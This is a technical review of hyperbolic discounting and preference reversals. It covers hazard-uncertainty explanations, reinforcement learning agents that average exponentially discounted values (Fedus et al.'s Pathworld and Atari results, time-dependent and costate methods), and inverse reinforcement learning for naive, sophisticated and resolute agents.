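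These are quasi-hyperbolic weights with β = 0.5 and δ = 1. But when tomorrow comes and the 16 is on offer, the person learns that this promise is reliable. The 30 is now worth its full value, so the person still waits for it. If the person were questioned on only one day, their answers would match those of the quasi-hyperbolic agent that takes the 16.

There is some evidence that people discount delayed rewards partly because they doubt they will receive them. Halevy cites an experiment by Alvin Mahrer in which children chose delayed rewards more often after learning to trust the person promising them. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* reports a study by Takahashi and colleagues in which people's discounting correlated with how quickly their estimated chance of receiving a reward fell as the delay grew. Neither result shows that people revise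 those doubts by Bayes' rule when a promise is kept.

The explanation is harder to apply to death itself, because the risk of dying rises with age in adults. To account for this, Halevy models each person's hazard as an unknown personal frailty multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with age at rate b. Surviving lowers a person's estimate of their frailty, while ageing raises the hazard for everyone. If the prior over frailty is exponential, the expected hazard falls only if b is smaller than the initial expected hazard. Human mortality rises by roughly 9% with each year of adult age, so the initial expected risk of death would have to exceed roughly 9% a year, far more than young adults face. A much more spread-out prior would relax this condition.

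Halevy finds some support for heavy updating in surveys of older people. They estimate their chance of reaching a given age quite accurately, but overestimate their chance of reaching an even older age if they survive to the first.

### How the reversal returns

Sozou's agent reverses its preference if it restarts its original discount curve on day 1. It then values the 30 at 15 and takes the 16. Uncertainty about the hazard does not justify this reversal, because restarting the curve ignores what the agent learned about the hazard by surviving a day.

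A redrawn hazard causes a reversal only if the agent did not expect it, and in that case the agent is responding to a change in its environment. Suppose the environment draws a new hazard from the same prior on day 1. Surviving day 0 is then irrelevant, and on day 1 the 30 is worth only 15, less than the 16. An agent that expects the new draw never plans to wait for the 30. To collect it, the agent must survive two independent draws, each with probability 1/2, so on day 0 the 30 is worth 7.5 and the 16 is worth 8. With a new draw every day, the agent's weights are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which is exponential discounting with γ = 0.5.

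Fedus and colleagues use the hazard interpretation to train agents. They draw the hazard once at the start of each episode (one run through a task) and hold it fixed. They prove that hyperbolic discounting in an environment with no hazard gives every policy the same value as no discounting in an environment with Sozou's distribution of hazards. This makes 1/(1 + kt) the right curve for a decision at the start of an episode. An agent that reapplied it at every later step would ignore the evidence, from its own survival, that the hazard is low.

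### Uncertainty about when rewards arrive

Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, point out that Sozou's model does not produce changes of mind. They note that researchers use "hyperbolic discounting" to mean two things. One is greater patience in choices between more distant rewards, which Sozou explains. The other is changing one's mind as time passes, which concerned Strotz. They illustrate the second with an example from Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, in which people asked in February prefer seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 to eight hours on April 15, but want to postpone the work when April 1 arrives.

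According to Dasgupta and Maskin, Sozou's model "predicts just the opposite" in this case. A person who still has the task in late March has learned that the hazard is low, and should be even more determined not to postpone it. This follows from the formulas only if the two options face separate risks at the same unknown rate. The survival of both is then twice as much evidence that the rate is low, so the person becomes more patient. In the running example, the 30 would be worth 22.5 on day 1 instead of 20. If a single hazard threatens the task on either date, the ratio between the weights for April 1 and April 15 stays the same. Neither version gives the reversal that O'Donoghue and Rabin describe.

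Dasgupta and Maskin get reversals from a different uncertainty. They imagine a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen. A flock of crows may eat the fruit first, at a constant and known hazard rate r, so the bird discounts exponentially. The berries will most likely ripen at time T but may ripen earlier, with a probability density of q at each moment before T. If the fruit is worth V, the bird's expected payoff is

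V × [∫ qe^(−rt) dt + (1 − qT)e^(−rT)],

with the integral running from 0 to T. Blackberries on another bush are worth more but will probably ripen later, and the bird can watch only one bush at a time.

The chance of early ripening adds more to the value of the blackberries, because they are the larger prize and have more time to ripen early. As time passes and nothing ripens, that chance shrinks for both bushes, which reduces the value of the blackberries more. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that if the bird is ever indifferent between the bushes before the raspberries are due, it prefers the blackberries at all times before that moment and the raspberries from that moment until the raspberries are due.

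In the running example, the effect appears if the agent has an even chance of surviving each day and each payment has a 10% chance per day of arriving early. The 16 then has a 10% chance of arriving before day 1, and the 30 has a 20% chance of arriving before day 2. On day 0 the payments are worth 8.35 and 9.25, so the agent plans to wait for the 30. If the 30 has not arrived by day 1, its chance of arriving early has dropped to 11%. It is now worth 15.74, so the agent takes the 16. Without early arrivals, the payments would be worth 8 and 7.5 on day 0, and the agent would not have planned to wait.

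This reversal is a response to the information that nothing has arrived, not an inconsistency. If the 16 can still be collected on day 1, the agent's day-0 weights give the plan "wait for the 30, but switch if it has not come by day 1" a value of 9.36, compared with 9.25 for waiting to the end. The agent therefore plans the possible switch from the beginning. It would give up some reward to keep the option open, whereas a sophisticated hyperbolic agent would give up some to remove it. Dasgupta and Maskin agree that their bird would not want to restrict its own later choices.

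The result requires that, at each moment, the sooner payment be at least as likely to arrive as the later one, but not so much more likely that it has the higher expected payoff from arriving at that moment. If only the sooner payment could arrive early, a period without news would make it less attractive and the effect would reverse. *Microfoundations of Discounting* (2019) objects more broadly to explanations of this kind, arguing that adding uncertainty about payment is not a general way to obtain a hyperbola.

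### An urge that outlives its reason

To explain why pigeons commit themselves, Dasgupta and Maskin add an evolutionary argument. An animal can see how large a reward is and roughly when it is due, but not the probability that it will come early. Evolution therefore gives the animal an urge to switch that suits the uncertainty its species usually faced. In a laboratory where food always arrives exactly on time, the bird still feels the urge, although it has learned nothing that justifies switching. Switching is then a real inconsistency, and a bird that faces the same choice many times can do better by learning to prevent the switch.

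Dasgupta and Maskin compare this account with the experiments that Rachlin and Green began. In their simplified description, few birds in the early rounds often pecked the key that prevented switching. Most of those that later pecked it regularly had often switched from the larger reward to the smaller one. Both findings fit the theory, but they would also fit a bird that discounts hyperbolically and learns from experience, like Kurth-Nelson and Redish's simulated program. A more direct test, which Dasgupta and Maskin leave to future research, would examine the choices a species faces in the wild and check whether its food tends to arrive early in the way the theory requires. They also find it puzzling that birds did not evolve a way to turn off the urge to switch once they had learned from experience that it was harmful, and suggest that learning to commit may have been a good enough substitute.

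## Training deep reinforcement learning agents to discount hyperbolically

Most reinforcement learning programs estimate an action's value from the value of the state it leads to, so they don't have to look far ahead. The usual form of this method relies on exponential discounting. Most programs that discount hyperbolically avoid this limitation by learning many exponentially discounted values at once and averaging them. Fedus and colleagues built such an agent in 2019 using deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network estimates the values.

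### The one-step recursion

Q-learning, a widely used method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. This Q-value is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and chooses the best actions from then on. The program does not have to wait for all those rewards before it learns. After each action it observes a reward r and a new state s′, and it moves Q(s, a) a little way towards

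r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. Researchers call this bootstrapping, because the program uses one estimate to correct another. Psychologists use the same rule to model how people learn, as *A Competition of Critics in Human Decision-Making* explains.

Suppose a program must choose between 16 units of utility on day 1 and 30 on day 2, with γ = 0.9. On day 1, waiting is worth 0.9 × 30 = 27 and taking the smaller reward is worth 16. On day 0, reaching this choice is therefore worth 0.9 × 27 = 24.3, the same as the direct calculation, 30 × 0.9². The program can calculate this value one day at a time, without keeping track of the reward's total delay.

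Discounting also helps agents learn. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it makes each update shrink the differences between sets of value estimates, so repeated updates converge on a single set. Computer scientists therefore often treat the discount factor γ as a setting to tune, while economists treat it as a fact about a person's preferences.

With hyperbolic discounting and k = 1, the recursion fails because no single multiplier gives the right value for both rewards. Going back from day 1 to day 0, the value of the 16 should fall by half, from 16 to 8, while the value of the 30 should fall by only a third, from 15 to 10. The program cannot choose the right multiplier from the stored Q-value either, because a single number per state and action does not record how far away the rewards are. A Q-value of 15 could mean 15 units now, which should be worth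 7.5 a day earlier, or 30 units tomorrow, which should be worth 10.

Ko and Huh (2026), in *Beyond the Bellman Recursion*, trace the failure to two separate properties. Let D(s, t) be the weight that an agent at time s gives to a reward at time t, with D(s, s) = 1. The weights are multiplicative if

D(s, t) = D(s, u) × D(u, t)

for every time u in between, and time homogeneous if they depend only on the delay t − s. Under mild conditions, only exponential weights have both properties.

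The sliding hyperbola is time homogeneous but not multiplicative. It gives a reward two days away a weight of 1/3, while two one-day steps give 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Attaching the hyperbolic weights to fixed dates makes them multiplicative, but they are no longer time homogeneous because the daily discount factor changes. It is 1/2 for the first day and 2/3 for the second, which multiply to 1/3. Values can still be computed recursively, but the recursion needs a different multiplier on each date, and the value of a state also depends on the date.

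Multiplicative weights are proportional from one age to the next, which is the condition for time consistency in Lattimore and Hutter's Theorem 13. An agent can therefore compute its own values with a one-step recursion only if its weights are time consistent.

### Early models of hyperbolic learning

Replacing γ with a hyperbolic discount function at each step does not make an agent discount hyperbolically over multiple steps. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009) showed why in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*. They compared an agent that waits ten time-steps in a single state with one that passes through ten states of one time-step each, for the same reward. With k = 1, the single state gives the reward a weight of 1/11, or about 0.09. In the chain of ten states, each one-step delay halves the value, so the weight is 1/1024. The agent discounts hyperbolically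 within a state but exponentially between states, so how much it discounts a reward depends on how the designer divides the delay into states.

Kurth-Nelson and Redish avoided this with the μAgents from their later study of commitment. The μAgents' discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Over ten steps, a μAgent with factor γ multiplies a reward by γ¹⁰, and the average of γ¹⁰ over all the μAgents is 1/11, however the designer divides the delay. Each μAgent must store its own values, because when the μAgents shared one set, each step reduced the shared values by the average factor, 1/2, and the chain again produced exponential discounting.

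The researchers checked the result with a procedure devised by the psychologist James Mazur. The program chose between two rewards at different delays, and they adjusted one delay until it chose both equally often. For an exponential agent, each extra second of delay on the smaller reward must be matched by one extra second on the larger reward to keep the two equally attractive. For a hyperbolic agent, the matching delay is the ratio of the larger reward to the smaller, so with rewards of 16 and 30 it would be 1.875 seconds. In simulation, the program's choices followed the hyperbolic rule. The test measures the shape of the discount curve at the moment of choice and does not track whether the agent keeps to a plan over time.

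William Alexander and Joshua Brown found another solution in 2010, which uses the stored value itself as a clock. As *Discounting of reward sequences* presents it, the recursion is

V(t) = [R(t + 1) + V(t + 1)] / [1 + kV(t + 1)/r̄],

where V is the value of the current state, R is the next reward and r̄ is the total reward the program expects on the trial. If the stored value is small compared with r̄, the reward must be far away, so the program discounts it less for the next step. With a single reward of 30 and k = 1, the values going back from the reward are 30, 15, 10 and 7.5, exactly as the hyperbola requires.

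This works because only one reward is involved. With several rewards, a small value no longer shows how far away each one is. The recursion then makes a reward more valuable when others are close to it in time. *Discounting of reward sequences* tested whether people do the same by having twenty-five participants choose between an immediate sum and three later payments of $1,000. A model that discounts each payment separately and adds up the results, as the μAgents do, generally fitted their choices better. The recursion also requires r̄ to be set in advance. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* adds that methods of this kind cannot find the best policy for a discount function specified by the designer, because they represent time only through the size of the value.

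### A hyperbola as an average of exponentials

Fedus and colleagues built on the μAgents. They start from the identity

∫ γ^(kt) dγ = 1/(1 + kt),

with the integral running over γ from 0 to 1. For a fixed delay t, the left-hand side is the average weight that exponential agents with factors γ^k give to a reward, when γ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Since a Q-value is a weighted sum of rewards, the same averaging applies to whole Q-values. A program can learn an ordinary Q-value for each factor and average them to get the hyperbolic one.

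Their Lemma 5.1 extends this to other discount functions. If there are weights w(γ) such that

d(t) = ∫ w(γ)γ^t dγ

for every delay t, then for any fixed policy π,

Q_π(s, a) under d = ∫ w(γ) [Q_π(s, a) under γ^t] dγ.

The proof expresses the Q-value as an expected sum of rewards, replaces d(t) with its integral and moves the integral outside the sum, which is valid if the sums are finite. For hyperbolic discounting, the weight is w(γ) = (1/k)γ^(1/k − 1). This is Sozou's distribution of hazards with each hazard λ rewritten as a discount factor, γ = e^(−λ). With k = 1, all factors get equal weight. With k = 0.05, the weight is 20γ¹⁹, which is concentrated near γ = 1, and half of the total weight is on factors above 0.966.

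No program can learn infinitely many Q-values, so Fedus and colleagues choose a finite list of factors and replace the integral with a Riemann sum, which adds up the areas of thin rectangles under a curve:

Q(s, a) ≈ Σ (γᵢ₊₁ − γᵢ) w(γᵢ) Qᵢ(s, a).

Here Qᵢ is the Q-value for factor γᵢ. They place more of the factors near 1, where small changes in γ matter most at long delays.

Averaging a few exponential discount factors is enough to approximate a hyperbola at short delays. With k = 1 and ten equally weighted factors (0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95), the average discount is 0.5 for a reward one day away, the same as the hyperbola's, and 0.3325 for a reward two days away, compared with the hyperbola's 1/3. The rewards of 16 and 30 are then worth 8 and 9.98 on day 0, and 16 and 15 on day 1, so the agent's preference still switches from the 30 to the 16. At a delay of 50 days, the average is 0.0077, less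 than half the hyperbola's 0.0196. Almost all of it comes from the factor of 0.95 by then, so the curve is practically exponential. With any finite list of factors below 1, the average falls too quickly to match the hyperbola at long enough delays.

Adding discount factors very close to 1 would make the estimated values more accurate, but Q-learning can become unstable with such factors, so Fedus and colleagues cap the largest one. In a simple test environment with k = 0.05, the mean squared error of the estimated values was 0.002 with a cap of 0.999, 0.233 with a cap of 0.99 and 1.638 with a cap of 0.95.

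The agent learns all the Q-values with a single neural network. Most of the network turns the current state into an internal representation that is shared across all discount factors. Each factor has its own small output layer, or head, which converts the representation into Q-values, so an extra factor adds little computation. To act, the agent combines the heads' Q-values using the weights above and takes the action with the highest total.

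### Which later actions the heads assume

Lemma 5.1 holds for one fixed policy, so every head must estimate the value of the same future behaviour and differ only in its discount factor. Ordinary Q-learning run separately for each discount factor does not meet this condition. Each head would bootstrap on the action with the highest value under its own Q-values, so heads with higher discount factors would use estimates based on more patient future behaviour, even though the agent can follow only one policy.

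In the running example, suppose that on day 0 the hyperbolic agent with k = 1 can either accept an immediate payment or continue to day 1 and choose between the 16 and the 30. The value of continuing is 30γ² for heads with γ above 16/30, based on waiting for the 30, and 16γ for heads with a lower γ, based on taking the 16. The average over all the heads is 10.76. No policy is worth that much to the agent, because on day 0 the 30 is worth 10 and the 16 is worth 8.

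| Later actions that the heads assume | Day-0 value of continuing | Offer of 9 | Offer of 10.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each head's own best action | 10.76 | Refuses | Refuses |
| The agent's best plan on day 0 | 10 | Refuses | Accepts |
| The action the agent will take on day 1 | 8 | Accepts | Accepts |

The middle row is the naive agent from the earlier sections. An agent whose heads each use their own best action also fails to anticipate its later choice, and it overestimates the value of waiting even more. It turns down 10.5 on day 0, then takes the 16 on day 1. Any error is an overestimate, because using the best policy for each head separately can never lower the average.

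In the last row, all the heads bootstrap on the agent's actual choice, so the lemma applies and the value of continuing includes the effect of the coming reversal. The agent still reverses if it reaches day 1, but it accounts for this on day 0, as a sophisticated agent does.

Fedus and colleagues do not make clear which of these agents they built. They say they learn the values for each discount factor through "standard Q-learning", which would put their agent in the first row. But their equations define every Q-value for a common policy π, and they never specify the next action in each head's learning target. If they did use the standard target, their proof does not apply to the values the network learned, except in environments where the agent has no further choices to make.

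### One decision in Pathworld

In Pathworld, the test environment used by Fedus and colleagues, the agent makes one decision. It chooses a path, then follows it until it reaches the end or dies. Path i has a length of i² steps and a reward of i at the end, so longer paths end in larger rewards but expose the agent to danger for longer. Fedus and colleagues trained the agent with hyperbolic discounting and no hazard, then compared its estimates with the true expected rewards under hazards drawn from Sozou's distribution.

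With k = 0.05 in both the agent and the environment, the mean squared error over the paths was 0.002. The best single exponential factor, 0.975, had an error of 0.566. These errors measure how well each agent estimates the paths' values, and an agent can estimate values badly and still choose well. The formulas give the following values for some of the paths.

| Path | Length | Reward | Hyperbolic value, k = 0.05 | Exponential value, γ = 0.975 |
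|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.81 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 2.22 | 2.67 |
| 5 | 25 | 5 | 2.22 | 2.66 |
| 8 | 64 | 8 | 1.90 | 1.58 |

Paths 4 and 5 are exactly tied for best under the true distribution of hazards, and the exponential agent picks path 4, so it does as well as the hyperbolic agent despite its much larger error. Fedus and colleagues acknowledge that a tuned γ selects a best path, but argue that the exponential agent would do worse if that path were unavailable. This is true of some sets of paths. For example, given only paths 2 and 8, the exponential agent would wrongly choose path 2.

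The hyperbolic agent's advantage in accuracy also depends on knowing the hazards. A hyperbolic agent with k = 0.1 had an error of 0.493, and one with k = 0.025 had an error of 0.814, which was higher than the best exponential agent's. When the true hazards came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the errors were 0.235 for the hyperbolic agent and 0.266 for the exponential agent with γ = 0.975. Fedus and colleagues conclude that hyperbolic discounting is more robust to mistakes about risk. The results support this conclusion when the comparison is with exponential agents whose discount factors were badly chosen, some of which had errors above 2, but support it much less when the factor was well chosen.

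Pathworld tests whether an average of exponentially discounted values approximates the hyperbolically discounted value, and it does for a decision at the start of an episode. Pathworld cannot show a preference reversal, because the agent never gets a chance to reconsider.

### Atari games

Fedus and colleagues then trained agents on Atari 2600 video games, in which an agent makes thousands of decisions per episode. They started from a version of Rainbow, a strong Q-learning agent that combines several improvements to earlier game-playing networks. Their hyperbolic agent scored higher than Rainbow on 14 of 19 randomly selected games, with three training runs for each game.

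Unlike Rainbow, the hyperbolic agent learned values for many discount factors and acted on a hyperbolic average of those values. Another agent, Multi-Rainbow, was built to separate the effects of these two changes. It learned values for the same discount factors but acted only on the head with the largest one, so it discounted exponentially when choosing actions. It performed about as well as the hyperbolic agent, with no significant difference between them.

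They concluded that the improvement came from learning over many horizons. Predicting rewards on several timescales seems to give the network a more useful representation of the game, even if most of the predictions never affect an action. Across 60 games, Multi-Rainbow averaged higher than Rainbow on 39, lower on 18 and the same on 3. Some differences were very large, with the score rising from about 11,800 to 65,000 on *Seaquest* and falling from about 21,600 to 900 on *Private Eye*. Each game had only three runs, so some of this variation may be luck.

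The agents' settings suggest another reason why acting on hyperbolic values made little difference. Fedus and colleagues list ten discount factors for their multi-horizon agents, capped at 0.99, and an exponent k of 0.01. If the hyperbolic agent used the same values, the cap excluded most of the weight that makes up the hyperbola, since half of the weight for k = 0.01 belongs to factors above 0.993. Even with unlimited factors below the cap, the agent's discounting at delay t would be proportional to 0.99^t/(1 + 0.01t). At a delay of 100 steps this gives 0.18, compared with 0.5 for the true hyperbola and 0.37 for the exponential agent with γ = 0.99. The agent would have been less patient than the exponential agent at every delay. As the delay grew, the share of its value that a reward keeps over one more step would have risen only from 98% to 99%, which allows few preference reversals.

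The agent combined its heads with the same weights in every state, so its discounting was sliding, whatever its exact curve. It restarted the curve at each step as if the episode had just begun. If its heads used the standard Q-learning target, it was also naive, because its values did not account for its later choices. Game scores cannot show whether it changed its plans. A test would have to measure the agent's preference while both rewards are still distant, for example by offering to remove one of them, as Kurth-Nelson and Redish did for their simulated program.

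### Values that depend on the date

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* criticises the 2019 agent because its values and policy do not change with time. It proposes a method for continuous time in which the value V(x, t) depends on both the state x and the time t since the start. At time t, the agent weights a reward at a later time τ by S(τ)/S(t), the chance of surviving to τ after surviving to t. These weights are multiplicative, so a recursion exists. In continuous time, it takes the form of a Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation,

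α(t)V = max [R + ∂V/∂t + the expected rate of change in V as the state moves],

where α(t) is the hazard rate at time t, R is the current rate of reward, and the maximum is over the agent's actions. The left-hand side is the value that the agent expects to lose at each moment because it may not survive. With exponential discounting, α is constant and the term ∂V/∂t drops out if neither the rewards nor the environment change with time.

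A neural network represents V and takes time as an input. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the two sides of the equation at randomly chosen states and times. The method requires a model of the environment in advance and allows only finitely many actions. The discount function is (1 + t/β₀)^(−α₀), with α₀ > 1 because the weights of the ordinary hyperbola, where α₀ = 1, have no finite sum.

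In one experiment, an agent receives a steady income and can spend it for immediate reward or invest it to earn interest. In the other, an agent moves along a line with a small reward nearby on one side and a larger, more distant one on the other. Both agents first choose the smaller, earlier reward and later switch to the larger, delayed one, because surviving has lowered their estimate of the hazard. An exponential agent in the same environments does not change its behaviour over time.

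*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* calls these switches preference reversals, but they go in the opposite direction to the pigeons' switch from the larger reward to the smaller one. The agent also plans them from the start. In the choice between 16 and 30, an agent that uses these time-dependent weights with k = 1 waits for the 30, as it planned. The experiments therefore did not test whether an agent abandons a plan. The criticism that a static policy cannot produce reversals applies only to planned reversals, because an agent that restarts the same hyperbola in every state can still switch from the 30 to the 16.

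Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, repeat the criticism and extend the time-dependent approach to risk-sensitive agents. Their agent learns the whole distribution of possible returns, whereas most methods learn only the average. It also keeps a running total of the rewards it has collected, so it can judge a risky choice by its effect on the final outcome. For problems with a known final step T, they work backwards from T with a separate policy for each step. The multiplier from step t to the next is d(t + 1)/d(t), which with k = 1 rises from 1/2 at the start to 10/11 at the tenth step. As the multiplier approaches 1, the usual guarantee that updates converge no longer holds, which is why they need a final step. For problems with no final step, they switch to exponential discounting after a chosen horizon and bound the resulting loss.

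One of their examples shows how discounting and risk interact. An agent on a grid chooses between six targets, whose rewards arrive after delays ranging from 1 step for the nearest to 11 for the farthest. An agent that cares only about average reward chooses the second-nearest target under exponential discounting with γ = 0.8 and the nearest under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1. A strongly risk-averse agent chooses the fourth-nearest target under exponential discounting and the farthest under hyperbolic discounting. The fourth-nearest gives a certain reward of 20 after 7 steps, while the farthest gives either 40 or 30 after 11. Delaying a reward from 7 steps to 11 leaves it with 41% of its discounted value under the exponential curve and 67% under the hyperbolic one. Hyperbolic discounting can therefore make an agent more or less patient than exponential discounting, depending on the delays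 being compared.

Moghimi and colleagues report that correcting the 2019 method with time-dependent policies improves its scores on Atari games. The improvement might come as much from patience as from time consistency, because an agent that keeps its original hyperbolic weights discounts less and less as an episode goes on. This should help in games where the final score does not depend on when the agent earns the points.

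They also say that their framework captures preference reversal, and they demonstrate this on a wealth-management problem. But their method is designed to find time-consistent policies, which they define as policies that are optimal at the start and remain optimal at every later decision. Their agent can make different choices at different dates. For example, it can choose $1 immediately over $1.10 a step later at the start, but wait for the larger sum when it faces the same choice a year on. It cannot plan to wait for the 30 and then take the 16 when nothing has changed.

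### Learning without the recursion

Ko and Huh keep the sliding weights and give up the recursion, rather than attaching the weights to dates. Their program simulates many possible futures from the current state and discounts each one from the moment of decision. It then calculates how much the total discounted reward would change if the current state were slightly different, a sensitivity that control theorists call the costate. The program chooses the action with the best combination of immediate reward and effect on the state, using the costate to value that effect.

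In the first stage of training, a neural network learns a rough policy from simulated futures. In the second, the program simulates further futures under that policy for each state where a decision is needed, averages the costates and calculates an improved action. No value passes from one step to the next, so the failure of the recursion does not matter. But the program must be able to differentiate the simulator, meaning calculate how small changes in the state affect everything that follows.

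When the weights are not multiplicative, Ko and Huh look for an equilibrium between the agent's selves at different times, as for a sophisticated agent. They prove that the improved actions are close to an exact solution if the rough policy and the costate estimates are accurate enough and several technical conditions hold. Their benchmarks include hyperbolic discounting in several dimensions, and they report better accuracy and stability than methods that rely on a learned value function. Accuracy here measures how well the solver works and does not show whether the agent would have preferred a different plan earlier, which a test for reversals would check.

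### Learning how to mix the horizons

The 2019 agent used fixed weights to combine its heads. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) lets the agent learn the weights and vary them from state to state. This work was motivated partly by recent neuroscience studies suggesting that different dopamine neurons track value over different timescales.

They first show that the best discount factor, γ, depends on the task. In one example, going left brings 10 immediately, while going right brings 0, then 50, then −50. An agent goes right if γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. A less patient agent discounts the 50 too heavily to wait for it, while for a more patient one the later loss cancels too much of the gain. In a task of collecting 40 rewards scattered over a grid, the best factors corresponded to looking about 16 to 32 steps ahead. In another task, with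 a distant jackpot that disappeared after a time limit, the best factor corresponded to about 128 steps.

Their agent stores values in tables, one per discount factor, rather than in a deep network. Each table estimates the value of the policy the agent is following, including its occasional random actions, so all the values describe the same behaviour, as Lemma 5.1 requires. A small network then assigns each table a weight that depends on the current state, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest weighted average value.

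Training adjusts these weights to bring the average closer to satisfying the one-step recursion with γ = 1. The agent therefore learns to maximize total undiscounted reward, and uses the discounted values only to compute the average. Nothing in this objective makes the mixture hyperbolic. Because the weights depend on the state, the agent can also discount the same future reward inconsistently as it moves between states, although the undiscounted target does not encourage this.

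Samiei and colleagues trained the agent on three tasks in a row, with 4,000 episodes of each, and did ten training runs. The agent adapted to each change and earned between 36 and 40 points per episode, close to the best agents with a single discount factor. The weights were less reliable. On the third task, the agent favored discount factors that do worse on their own in five of the runs, yet it still learned to reach the jackpot every time. The experiments measured rewards and the weights on each horizon but did not test for preference reversals.

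## Inferring how an agent discounts from its choices

The designers of a reinforcement learning agent choose its discount function. For a person, an animal or a language model, researchers have to infer the function from choices. Every choice depends on what the rewards are worth to the agent, how it discounts delay, and whether it foresees its later choices. A wrong assumption about one of these leads to wrong estimates of the others.

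The sophisticated hyperbolic agent described earlier accepts 9 units on day 0 because it knows it would later take the 16 instead of the 30. An observer who thinks the agent is naive will underestimate the later reward, because a naive agent with k = 1 would accept the 9 only if that reward were below 27. If the observer knows that the reward is 30, they will instead overestimate k, putting it above 1.17. An observer who assumes exponential discounting would conclude that γ is below 0.55, and would not expect the agent to give up reward to have the 16 removed.

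### Inferring preferences from a route

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a program that estimates all three at once. Its data are the routes imaginary people take across a small grid of streets to find lunch. The grid has a Vegetarian Cafe, a Noodle Shop and two branches of a Donut Store. One branch is slightly closer to the starting point, and the other is on the shortest route to the Cafe.

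Alice sets off along the shortest route to the Cafe but stops to eat at a Donut Store on the way. If she had wanted a donut all along, she would have gone to the closer branch. Her route makes sense if she prefers the Cafe from a distance and is naive, meaning she does not expect the donuts to tempt her up close. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route to the Cafe that avoids the Donut Store.

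In the program, a restaurant gives one amount of utility on arrival and another a step later, so food can be tempting at first and less rewarding afterwards. An agent discounts hyperbolically and chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(α × expected utility). It acts at random when α = 0 and almost always takes the best action when α is very large. A naive agent predicts its next choice using one more step of delay, so it assumes it will still weigh utilities as it does now. A sophisticated agent resets the delay to 0 in its prediction, because the delay will be 0 when it makes that choice.

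The program compares possible agents that differ in their utilities, their beliefs about which restaurants are open, their values of k and α, and whether they are naive, sophisticated or do not discount. It starts with uniform probabilities over a limited range of each setting, then uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of agents likely to take the observed route. From Alice's route it infers that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must value the Cafe more than the donuts, or she would not have headed for it, but not by so much that she could walk past the donuts.

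If the Noodle Shop is closed, another possible explanation for Beth's route is that she wanted noodles, didn't know the shop was shut, and settled for the Cafe when she found out. A route caused by a false belief can therefore look like a strategy for avoiding temptation.

In another example, the same person eats at the Donut Store twice and at the Cafe once, taking Beth's long route. The program gives a 59% probability that this person prefers the Cafe. A version that doesn't allow for time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts, because it can only treat the trip to the Cafe as noise.

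Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's judgements. In the first experiment, 120 people saw Alice's or Beth's route after two earlier episodes that suggested a preference for the Cafe. The explanations they rated highest were that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. In the second, 71 people wrote their own explanations without seeing earlier episodes. The same three kinds of explanation were most likely for both these people and the program, but time inconsistency ranked below false beliefs and ordinary preferences in both cases.

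In the third experiment, 50 people saw the two donut lunches and the one at the Cafe, and 54% inferred a preference for the Cafe. The reported margin of error is 7 percentage points, though the usual formula for 50 yes-or-no answers gives about twice that. The result is evidence that people do not simply count visits, since counting would favor the donuts, but it does not establish that most people infer a preference for the Cafe. Agreement with human judges is also a limited standard, because the judges may be wrong. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority for further work.

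### What behaviour cannot reveal

Inferring an agent's rewards from its behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate ask how much about the rewards it could recover from unlimited observations. They study naive and sophisticated agents, as well as resolute ones, which keep to the plan they made at the start. Each agent acts with some noise, so better actions are more likely but not certain. Its environment ends within a fixed number of steps, which keeps hyperbolically discounted sums of rewards finite.

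In their main example, an agent with k = 1 can buy a gym membership for 1 unit. At the next step it can go home or exercise, which is worth −16 immediately and 30 a step later. Before buying, the agent values buying and exercising at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1. Once it has the membership, it values exercising at −16 + 15 = −1. Without noise, a resolute agent buys and exercises, a naive agent buys and goes home, and a sophisticated agent never buys.

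Someone watching the naive agent cannot tell that it values exercise. The table compares the original rewards with another set that leads to the same behaviour.

| | Original rewards | Alternative rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Benefit one step later | 30 | 0 |
| Naive agent's value of buying (going home is worth 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Naive agent's value of exercising (going home is worth 0) | −1 | −1 |
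| Best plan under exponential discounting, γ = 0.9 | Buy and exercise | Buy and go home |

With the alternative rewards, the agent likes owning a membership, dislikes exercise and gets no benefit from exercising. The noise in its choices depends only on the differences between action values, which are the same in both columns. The two agents therefore choose every action with the same probability, and observing their choices for longer would not tell them apart. An assistant designed to give the agent what it would choose with consistent weights would have to know which column was right.

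Skalse and Abate prove that this is a general problem. Two sets of rewards produce the same naive behaviour exactly when, in each state, switching from one set to the other changes the values of all available actions by the same amount. The same is true of sophisticated behaviour, with action values calculated assuming that later selves will make their own choices. A sophisticated agent can have several equilibria with different values, so Skalse and Abate use the one in which the agent chooses evenly between tied actions. They have no exact result for resolute agents, whose behaviour in a state can depend on how long the agents took to reach it.

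Their last two theorems concern an observer who infers rewards from an agent with one discount function and wants to plan with another. If the two functions weight the next step differently relative to the present, then in almost any environment where actions have effects, some other set of rewards fits the observed behaviour equally well but leads to different behaviour under the second function. If the functions agree on the next step and differ later, as 1/(1 + t) and 0.5^t do, the theorems guarantee this only for some environments.

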